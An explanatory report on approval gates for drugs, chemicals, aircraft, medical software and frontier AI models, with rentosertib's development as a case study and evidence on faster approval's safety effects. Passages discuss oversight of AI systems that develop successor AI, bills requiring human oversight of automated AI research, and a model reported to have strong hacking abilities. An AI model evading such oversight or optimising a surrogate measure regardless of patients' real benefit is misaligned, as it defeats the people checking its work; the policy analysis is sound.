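Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best-known medicines designed with AI. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose a protein to block and to generate molecules that might block it. By the company's account, it made and tested fewer than eighty molecules and had its candidate in about eighteen months. No public authority had to approve any of that work. Animal studies followed. American law requires a committee at the laboratory to approve experiments on species such as dogs and monkeys, but the committee's purpose is to protect the animals.

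Insilico ran its first human trials outside the United States. The first body outside the company that must approve a US trial is the ethics board, since the trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object. No American official has to approve an AI-designed drug until the company applies to sell it, which may be years after the first person took it.

Even then, the official is judging the drug. Singh, Zhou and Auclair (2025) explain in *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI* that the FDA treats the AI used to develop a medicine as one part of the development process and focuses on whether the final product is safe and works. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development excludes early discovery unless it directly affects patient safety. This approach is defensible as long as the evidence comes from experiments, because a trial tests a molecule equally well whether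 a person or an AI designed it.

The FDA's task changes if AI output replaces the experiments. Singh and colleagues imagine an application for a trial of an artificial protein with no natural counterpart, in which computer simulations have replaced the animal safety tests. The FDA would then have to judge the AI model, because it would have little other evidence. They propose extending oversight to the systems and processes that produce a drug. That would bring more of the research under official review, but the FDA would also need to understand many discovery tools, and most of the drug candidates those tools produce will fail anyway.

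#### A new industrial chemical

A chemical company can also do much of its research on a new substance before notifying the EPA. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* covers substances made in small quantities solely for research, and a company can use it without applying. The exemption has no weight limit, but the quantity must be no more than the research reasonably needs. The company may charge other laboratories for the substance but can't supply it to consumers. It has to warn the people who handle the substance of known health risks, and if the EPA questions the exemption, the company must prove it qualifies. The notice rules don't cover non-commercial research at universities and similar bodies, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2012). An automated laboratory could therefore make and test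 thousands of new substances without filing anything with the EPA.

When the company wants to sell the substance, it may not need a full premanufacture notice. The EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* describes a thirty-day review for substances made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The limit was 1,000 kilograms until the EPA raised it in 1995. Officials still assess the risk, and the company must keep to the uses, production site and safety controls it described. PFAS, the very persistent "forever chemicals", do not qualify.

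The EPA now receives more requests for this lighter route and a few smaller exemptions than it does full notices. In fiscal 2024 it received 242 exemption requests and 192 full notices. It granted 79 per cent of the exemption requests it completed between June 2016 and April 2025 and denied 14 per cent. The denial rate varies widely from year to year. The agency denied none of the 309 requests it completed in fiscal 2019 and 119 of the 304 it completed in fiscal 2022. Part of the rise is probably due to a policy of turning away PFAS, which the EPA adopted in 2021. Officials refuse exemption requests more often than they refuse full notices. If AI helps companies design many specialised substances that each sell in small amounts, the thirty-day review could become the main gate for new chemicals.

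#### An experimental aircraft

Aviation law requires permission at an earlier stage, because an official has to approve test flights as well as the eventual product. Engineers, or an AI system working for them, may design an aircraft, simulate it and test it on the ground without permission. But the FAA must issue an experimental certificate before a piloted prototype flies. The applicant explains the purpose of the experiment and estimates how many flights it will involve and where they will take place. The FAA then sets operating limits, which normally keep early flights away from populated areas and always rule out paying passengers.

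Small drones are the exception. A drone under 55 pounds needs registration and a licensed remote pilot, but no airworthiness certificate. A company could have AI design a hundred such drones and fly them all in quick succession, as long as it kept to the general limits on height and distance.

### Which software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A program that looks for tumours on a scan is therefore a device, but one that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein is a research tool, which the FDA does not review. When a device uses AI, the FDA examines the AI itself. Singh and colleagues say reviewers assess its performance, its transparency and the integrity of its data, among other things. A manufacturer can also agree with the FDA in advance which later changes to the software it may make without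 applying again.

In 2016 Congress took some health software out of the medical device rules. One exclusion covers programs that advise doctors, as long as the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Another covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

The FDA read both exclusions more generously in its January 2026 guidance. Its 2022 guidance had counted a program as a device if it gave the doctor a single recommendation. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option makes clinical sense and the program meets the other conditions. In its guidance on wellness products, it now allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review, if they do it non-invasively and the maker doesn't market them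 for diagnosing or managing a disease.

More products can now reach the public without passing the gate, although Congress didn't change the law in 2026. The FDA made the change through guidance and could reverse it just as easily, because such guidance states how the agency intends to use its powers and doesn't bind it. The exclusion for advisory programs relies on doctors, instead of officials, to catch mistakes. That is reasonable if doctors check the programs' reasoning, but automation bias makes it less certain that they will.

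### Research that passes no gate at all

Mathematics, most software and AI research itself do not have to pass an approval gate of this kind. A mathematician can publish a proof, and a company can train an AI model or have one work on designing its successor, without asking permission. Laws on exports, secrecy and computer crime still apply, but none requires an official to approve the work in advance.

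In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No authority had approved the model's development. A June executive order responding to the news stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, which ended public access to them. By then the research was complete, and the government was restricting the use of its results.

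The Center, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, argues that this amounted to licensing without a statute. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a wider release. Officials could refuse, and the companies complied. But the administration has not published the framework it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone is judging the models on good evidence or by a consistent standard. The Center wants Congress to replace the practice with a law that provides for disclosure and judicial review.

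One proposal for automated AI research would begin by measuring it, without requiring anyone to get permission to continue. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to track how far AI systems develop later AI systems on their own. Evaluators could ask companies how much of that work goes ahead without human review.

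### Proposals for an AI approval gate

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, examines whether the FDA's method could work for the most advanced AI. He defines approval regulation as a veto combined with required experiments. The company must test the product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve it. Under this definition, a licence that a company gets by filling in a form doesn't qualify. The combination produces the evidence that AI Now values, and it also gives a company that plans more products good reason not to mislead an agency it will face again.

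Carpenter argues that approval gates rely on conditions that drugs largely meet. The regulator can identify the product, because a molecule is well defined. It knows which company is responsible and can observe the trials. It also knows most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely each harm is. AI meets these conditions poorly. The product is hard to identify when a developer keeps altering a model and customers adapt it further. Some of the feared harms have no known probability, and some could spread well beyond the person using the model.

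Carpenter considers approval more feasible if only a few companies can build the models. That condition seems unlikely to last if rivals can match the best models within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Carpenter still suggests that governments could try parts of an approval system and learn from the results, since AI rules may be easier to undo than rules in other fields.

Congress has had such proposals before it since at least 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which developers above a set threshold of computing power would have to submit their models for government testing before marketing them. Three more bills were on the table by December 2026, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the newsletter Transformer.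 All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.
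- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally.

A rule that applies only at release would let a company use an unreleased model for research for months without official approval. The SAFE AI Act would cover that use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require the developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No drug or chemical rule gives regulators that much control over a company's internal research, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after eighteen months, which is a long time in this field.

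#### Constitutional limits

American law treats a ban on releasing a product differently from a ban on publishing research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that courts would probably allow an approval requirement for AI models if Congress clearly authorises it. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the algorithms used to build a model but probably not its weights, the numbers that training produces. The law on this is unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that software can be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

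Mark and Scher expect much more legal trouble for a scheme that classified AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear research. Stopping people from publishing ideas is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Congress therefore has far more freedom to gate AI models than to gate the discoveries behind them. The SAFE AI Act's limits on automated research fall in between, since they would restrict how a company works rather than what it may publish.

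Free-speech law could also determine the default when a regulator doesn't decide. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to allow a prompt court ruling. If judges applied that standard to AI models, a regulator could not keep a model off the market indefinitely by failing to decide, though the FDA can do this with a drug.

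#### The opponents' case and the replies

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues against this, partly on the familiar grounds that delaying drugs causes deaths. It says delay would be worse for AI, because a model is often obsolete within ten to fifteen months and a late one holds back every industry that might have used it. It also says that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers and a long wait. The article's alternative is voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats.

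Some of these objections have reasonable answers. Testing a model doesn't involve following patients for years, so approval needn't take as long as it does for a drug. A threshold like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would spare most small developers. On voluntary testing, Schiff (2026) replies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and that this failed.

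The objection about delay is harder to dismiss if the regulator is short of staff. A deadline would protect developers, but it can weaken the gate, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) shows in its comments on one proposed framework. Under that framework, CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but it can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI hasn't finished in time. The requirement is therefore weak if the agency can't keep up.

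The opponents' best argument is that AI models are general-purpose tools. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use in stated patients. A model has no fixed set of uses, so nobody can say in general what would prove it safe, and Carpenter's analysis supports the opponents on this. A legislature could narrow the question to a few grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and officials could probably test for those. But the public would learn little from such an approval about the model's other uses, including the research a company might assign it.

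## How long approval takes and where the time goes

A new drug typically takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, and the FDA spends roughly one of those years deciding whether to approve it. The company uses the rest to find the molecule, test it in animals and people, and organise the next step. The split is different for devices and aircraft. It matters because AI can speed up laboratory and office work but can't make a disease progress faster.

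### The decade behind a new drug

In *Drug Development*, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimated the average length of each stage for the US health department. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages for 2011 to 2020, converted here to months.

| Stage | Sertkaya and Berger | 2011–2020 averages |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 months | not given |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 28 months |
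| Phase 2 | 34 months | 43 months |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 40 months |
| FDA review | 16 months | 16 months |

Sertkaya and Berger's figure for review time includes the time applicants spend answering the FDA's questions, so the agency's own share is smaller. The stages overlap, because a company often starts phase 2 before finishing phase 1. Sertkaya and Berger's averages add up to a little under ten years once the overlaps are subtracted, and the review takes about a seventh of that.

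Clinical development took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at the trial company IQVIA. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, had put the gaps between trials at 17 months per programme in its previous annual report, and the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they had lengthened by three months. A typical drug therefore spends longer between trials than under review.

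The FDA nearly always decides on time. For fiscal 2024 applications for drugs with a new active ingredient, it met its six-month goal for priority reviews 95 per cent of the time and its ten-month goal for standard reviews 93 per cent of the time. Counting the filing period, the median time from submission to approval is now about eight months for priority drugs and twelve for standard ones. A refusal adds much more time, since the applicant may need to run another trial and the FDA can then take up to six months to review a major resubmission. But of the 46 novel drugs the agency approved in 2025, 39 were approved in the first round of review, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

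Some of the authority's time falls within the testing stages. Companies often ask to meet the FDA before they commit to a pivotal trial, and the agency aims to schedule these end-of-phase meetings within seventy days. In fiscal 2025 it also received 239 responses to clinical holds, and it missed its thirty-day goal for answering about one in nine of those that had come due. These waits are usually short compared with a trial, lasting weeks or a few months, but they can delay the whole programme.

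### Rentosertib from target to phase 3

So far, AI has shortened the early part of this path, as Insilico Medicine's lung drug shows. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes that work. One AI system ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, published papers, grant applications and earlier trials, and put an enzyme called TNIK at the top. A second system generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. The first molecules blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly, and liver tests showed that the body would clear them too fast. The team had to revise the design. Going from target to candidate took eighteen months, including the revision. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for early discovery, so AI saved 1 to 2.5 years.

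After that, the pace was ordinary. The table combines dates from Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, with the plan Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The first three stage lengths are approximate, and everything after July 2026 is a forecast.

| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | from end of 2019 | 18 |
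| Further laboratory and animal tests | to mid-2022 | 12 |
| Phase 1, healthy volunteers | to mid-2023 | 12 |
| Phase 2a, 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Gap before phase 3 | to July 2026 | 23 |
| Phase 3, recruiting 320 patients | to November 2028 | 28 |
| Last patients' treatment and first results | to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | to March 2030 | 3 |
| Review | to September 2030 | 6 |

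The whole path would take nearly eleven years, including six months for the authority's review. The phase 3 trial is in China, so the Chinese regulator would presumably decide first. Getting from the start of phase 3 to approval would take 4.2 years, which is also the median in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*. That paper covers only nine companies and a different kind of drug. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work before a candidate exists, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

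The company still needs a large trial because the phase 2a results left it uncertain whether the drug improves lung capacity. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. The eighteen patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, and the seventeen on placebo lost an average of 20. The difference is about 119 millilitres, but with so few patients the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −11 to 248. The interval just includes zero, so the drug might have had no effect, and using AI to design the molecule faster would not have reduced that uncertainty.

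Across the drug industry, AI seems to have improved the odds of success more than the speed of development. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in phase 1, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes without AI. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of working, they did no better than programmes without AI. The sample is small, and Roland found no effect on overall development time. Better odds could still save years, because a company whose drug fails in phase 2 has to start again with another molecule.

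### What AI could still shorten

Faster recruitment could save the most time. Insilico expects to need about fifty hospitals and clinics, so each would enrol around six patients in 28 months, or one every four or five months. Companies already use AI to identify suitable patients, and better searching could speed up enrolment. But the disease is uncommon, patients have to agree to take part, and each site needs staff to treat and monitor them.

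AI might also help companies choose a dose. Insilico's phase 2a trial tested three dosing schedules on about eighteen patients each, too few to compare the schedules reliably. Drug companies often run a larger phase 2b trial to settle the dose, but Insilico skipped it, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. If an AI model could predict the best dose from early blood tests and lung measurements, a company could skip phase 2b with less risk. Without such a prediction, Insilico may not learn until 2029 whether it chose the right dose.

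Paperwork and planning are easier to speed up. AI could draft trial plans and applications, and help a company decide sooner whether to continue. If it halved rentosertib's recruitment time, cut the gap before phase 3 to three months and reduced the preparation of the application to a few days, approval would come about three years earlier. That is six times the length of the entire review.

The year of treatment would remain. The disease rentosertib targets destroys the lungs over months and years, and the trial has to last long enough for a difference to appear between treated and untreated patients. Researchers testing a cancer drug meant to prevent relapse also have to wait until enough patients in the comparison group have relapsed. Some toxic effects are slow to appear too, so for a drug that people will take for years, international guidelines generally call for six months of dosing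 in rodents and nine in another species. The standard cancer test in rats lasts two years. Companies can run much of this animal work alongside human trials, but the rats still need two years of exposure.

Even this biological minimum depends partly on what officials accept as proof. Patients with the disease rentosertib is meant to treat typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, so a trial designed to show longer survival might need more patients or several years of follow-up. Trials usually measure lung capacity instead, which changes sooner. This is a sensible choice because lung capacity matters to patients and predicts survival.

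### Devices

Most companies using the 510(k) route don't run a clinical trial, so review takes up a larger share of the total time than it does for drugs. In the first half of 2026, clearance took an average of about 156 days, about a week longer than before, according to figures from the investment firm BTIG reported in MedTech Dive. Premarket approval took about 599 days, up from 402 the year before. The agency had approved only 23 devices through that route by the end of June, and a few very slow cases pulled the average up.

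These totals include time the FDA spends waiting for the applicant, which its ninety-day clock for 510(k) submissions excludes. The agency's agreed goal is to meet that clock for 95 per cent of submissions, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. If it meets that goal, applicants account for roughly two of the five months. Janet Trunzo of the industry association AdvaMed says that the FDA and the industry later added goals for total time, with patients' access to devices in mind (Trunzo, 2025). The current total-time goal for 510(k) submissions is 112 days. According to MedTech Dive, the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would raise it to 128 days at first and return it to 112 by the end, while the goal for premarket approval would stay at 285. BTIG's averages are well above both goals, though its method may differ from the FDA's.

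Five months is short compared with a drug trial but long for software. A company that can retrain a diagnostic program in a few weeks may spend most of its time waiting for clearance. Faster review, or letting companies agree on later changes with the regulator in advance, would therefore help AI-based devices more than AI-designed drugs.

New chemicals also reach the EPA without years of human trials, but they often wait well beyond the legal deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished its reviews within ninety days less than a tenth of the time since 2017.

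### Aircraft

The FAA told Congress in 2019 that certification usually takes five to nine years for a completely new aircraft and three to five for a modified version of an existing one. Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. These periods include most of the engineering, because an aircraft manufacturer applies before it has built a prototype. A drug company applies for approval after its trials are finished, so the FDA's ten months aren't comparable with these figures.

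Boeing's 777X, a larger version of the 777 with new wings and engines, shows how hard it is to divide responsibility for a delay between manufacturer and regulator. Boeing launched it in 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. Engine trouble postponed the first flight until January 2020, and the fuselage tore open in a ground test just short of the required load. In 2021 the FAA refused to begin the test flights in which its own staff check the design, because it considered the aircraft's systems immature and some of the safety data inadequate. Those flights began in July 2024, but a month later Boeing grounded its test aircraft after finding a broken part in an engine mounting. In October 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery to 2027, citing slow progress in certification and reporting no new technical fault.

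Some of those years came from faults that any competent engineer would want to fix. Others came from the FAA's closer scrutiny after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing also had to produce the analyses that the FAA asked for, so part of the certification delay was Boeing's own work. AI could speed up design, simulation and documentation, and might catch some faults before physical tests do.

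Testing for metal fatigue is harder to speed up. Cracks can take tens of thousands of flights to appear, so engineers bend and pressurise a complete airframe on a rig that simulates a flight in minutes. The test can still take years. American rules let the FAA certify the aircraft before the test ends, provided no aircraft in service makes more than half the number of flights simulated so far. Deliveries can therefore begin while testing continues, and the limit keeps passengers off airframes that have made more flights than the evidence supports.

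### The decision or the evidence

For drugs, producing the evidence causes most of the delay. A new voucher scheme aims to cut some FDA reviews to one or two months, but that would save less than a year out of about ten. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the need for proof slows AI down, as does the fact that the fastest part of rentosertib's development needed no trial. But their argument is weaker if the delay comes from organising a trial rather than from biology. More than half the time planned between the start of rentosertib's phase 3 trial and its approval is for recruitment. If AI removed that delay, the authority would receive finished applications sooner and in greater numbers.

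Officials also influence how much evidence companies produce. Sertkaya and Berger found an average of 2.66 phase 3 trials per application, so companies sometimes run more than the two traditionally expected. Regulators can also accept less evidence. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that the typical drug for a rare disease spent 7.2 years in clinical development. The cancer drug adagrasib spent 2.9 years, and the FDA approved it on evidence that it shrank tumours, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

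Amodei and Tabarrok are therefore right that human decisions cause part of the delay, but for drugs the most important decisions are about how much evidence to require. A government that wanted AI-designed drugs much sooner would gain little by hurrying the reviewers. It would save more time by helping trials recruit participants, which wouldn't reduce the information reviewers get. Requiring less evidence would also save more time, but reviewers would know less when they decide.

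## What happened when approval was made faster

The United States has been trying to speed up approval for more than thirty years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about the results. Some reforms shorten the wait by hiring reviewers or committing the authority to a deadline, while requiring the same evidence as before. Others reduce the evidence an applicant must supply before sale, or let part of it come later. The two kinds can overlap, because an official with much less time to read a file will probably notice less of what is in it.

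| Route or reform | Effect on waiting | Effect on evidence before sale |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance (1976) | Shorter review than premarket approval | Comparison with an older device usually replaces a clinical trial |
| User fees and deadlines (1992) | More reviewers and target dates | None |
| Accelerated approval (1992) | Shorter or smaller trials | Proof of benefit to patients can come after sale |
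| National priority vouchers (2025) | Target of one to two months | None officially |

### User fees and deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA used drug companies' fees to hire reviewers and in return accepted target dates for its reviews. The target for standard drugs was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. The Act did not lower the standard of evidence.

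In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If officials were rushing to meet deadlines, the drugs approved just before them should have had more safety problems later. Of the deadline drugs, 14 per cent had a severe problem, meaning that they left the market for safety reasons or acquired a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. The figure for the other drugs was 3 per cent.

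The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to CTV News, the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among the deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter then admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 per cent of 88 deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

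These percentages are about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28 per cent were.

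The pattern could also arise because officials approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline over the doubtful ones, which would cause more problems however long the review lasted. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition, and the company's experience. In their sample of 337 drugs, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for deadline approvals as for others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is imprecise.

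Carpenter and colleagues have stronger evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a pending application in any given month. For priority drugs under the six-month target, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when officials and the company settle the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks. Economists at the FDA have continued to dispute the link between deadlines and safety.

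#### Rushing without a legal deadline

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar rush where no law required one. December accounts for 15 per cent of American drug approvals and 21 per cent of those in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Officials apparently like to finish pending work before a holiday. An annual quota can't explain the December rise at the FDA, because its reporting year ends in September.

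Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more novel, or that companies had timed their applications to arrive then. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the number of reported adverse effects per December drug was even higher, which suggests that workload makes the problem worse.

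Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals a year by about 240 extra reports of suspected harm for each drug, and assuming that 7.6 per cent of the reports concern deaths. The calculation is rough because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm, and popular drugs attract more reports. They also could not measure the benefits of faster approval. If regulators are usually too cautious, some hurry might help patients, although that would not be a reason to be less cautious only in December. The researchers suggest that officials review drugs approved during the rush again in January.

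#### What patients gained

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to compare the benefits and harms of the whole user-fee system. They estimated the economic value of having drugs on the market sooner and converted it into a gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. This upper limit assumes that user fees were to blame for every such withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

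Even on those assumptions, the gains are at least three times the losses. But the comparison leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with the wrong dose or an inadequate warning, a mistake that a hurried reviewer seems especially likely to make. It also doesn't separate the effects of the fees from those of the deadlines. The extra staff could account for much of the benefit and the deadlines for much of the harm, in which case Philipson's favourable result and Carpenter's unfavourable one would both be right. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reached roughly that conclusion in 2008, arguing in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times that the FDA could be just as efficient by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

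### Accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA also began approving some drugs on less evidence. Under accelerated approval, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale once trials show it improves a surrogate measure. A surrogate measure is a laboratory result or scan finding that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice, such as living longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

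In 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir 42 days after receiving the application, on evidence that it lowered the amount of virus in the blood and raised the number of immune cells. American deaths from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, largely because patients had begun to take such drugs in combination. Many people would have died if the FDA had waited for survival data. The amount of virus in the blood was a good surrogate for survival, because the virus causes the disease and a drug that suppresses it can be expected to help.

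Cancer drugs have a weaker record. They often receive accelerated approval because they shrink tumours, but patients whose tumours shrink do not always live longer. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 per cent. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, including at least nine whose confirmatory trials had shown neither benefit. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still awaiting a decision.

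Liu and colleagues show that for more than half of these uses, patients had been taking the drug for years without good evidence that they would live longer or feel better, although the sample is small. An oncologist could object that requiring such evidence is too strict. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides its effect on survival, and keeping a tumour from growing for several months may be valuable in itself.

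A surrogate can also improve while patients do worse. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Oxbryta, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin. Pfizer withdrew it in September 2024 after seeing more deaths and more painful crises among patients taking it in later studies. AI could make this problem more common, because a system that searches for molecules that improve a measure will get better at improving that measure whether or not patients benefit.

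#### Getting a drug off the market again

Accelerated approval reverses the default, so the drug stays on the market until the FDA or the company acts to remove it. A company earning money from the drug has little reason to finish a trial that might end its sales.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long removal could take. It received accelerated approval in 2011, and a larger trial found no benefit in 2019. FDA officials proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it. The agency did not withdraw approval until April 2023, so pregnant women could receive the drug for about four years after the trial failed.

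Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on progress every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. It first used that procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. The Pepaxto case was fairly easy because the drug's maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

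The requirement to start the trial early is probably the more useful change. Fashoyin-Aje, Mehta and colleagues (2022), who worked on cancer drugs at the FDA, examined the record before this change in *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval*. Unsuccessful uses left the market after a median of 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, compared with 7.3 years when it wasn't. An early start also makes recruitment easier, because patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting the older treatment once a doctor can prescribe the new drug.

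### 510(k) clearance and recalls

Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976 so that a modest change to an existing device would not require a whole new case for its safety. But each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next, so a series of small changes can produce a device quite unlike the original without any reviewer having to judge the total change.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such series back from DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moved in a metal socket. The series included 95 earlier devices and spanned more than five decades. DePuy did not have to test the ASR XL in a clinical trial before selling it. The company recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

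*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. Devices with 510(k) clearance accounted for 71 per cent, and devices with premarket approval for 19 per cent. Many devices capable of causing serious harm had therefore passed through 510(k), the lighter route. The figures do not show that lighter review causes recalls, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and gives only a few dozen new ones premarket approval, so one would expect most recalls to involve 510(k) devices.

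Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* by comparing 510(k) devices with one another. A company may base its application on a device that has since been recalled, provided the older device was lawfully on sale. When the older device's recall was in the most serious category, the new device was about six times as likely to have a recall in that category too. The new device may have inherited a design fault, but some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are risky whoever makes them, which would produce the same pattern.

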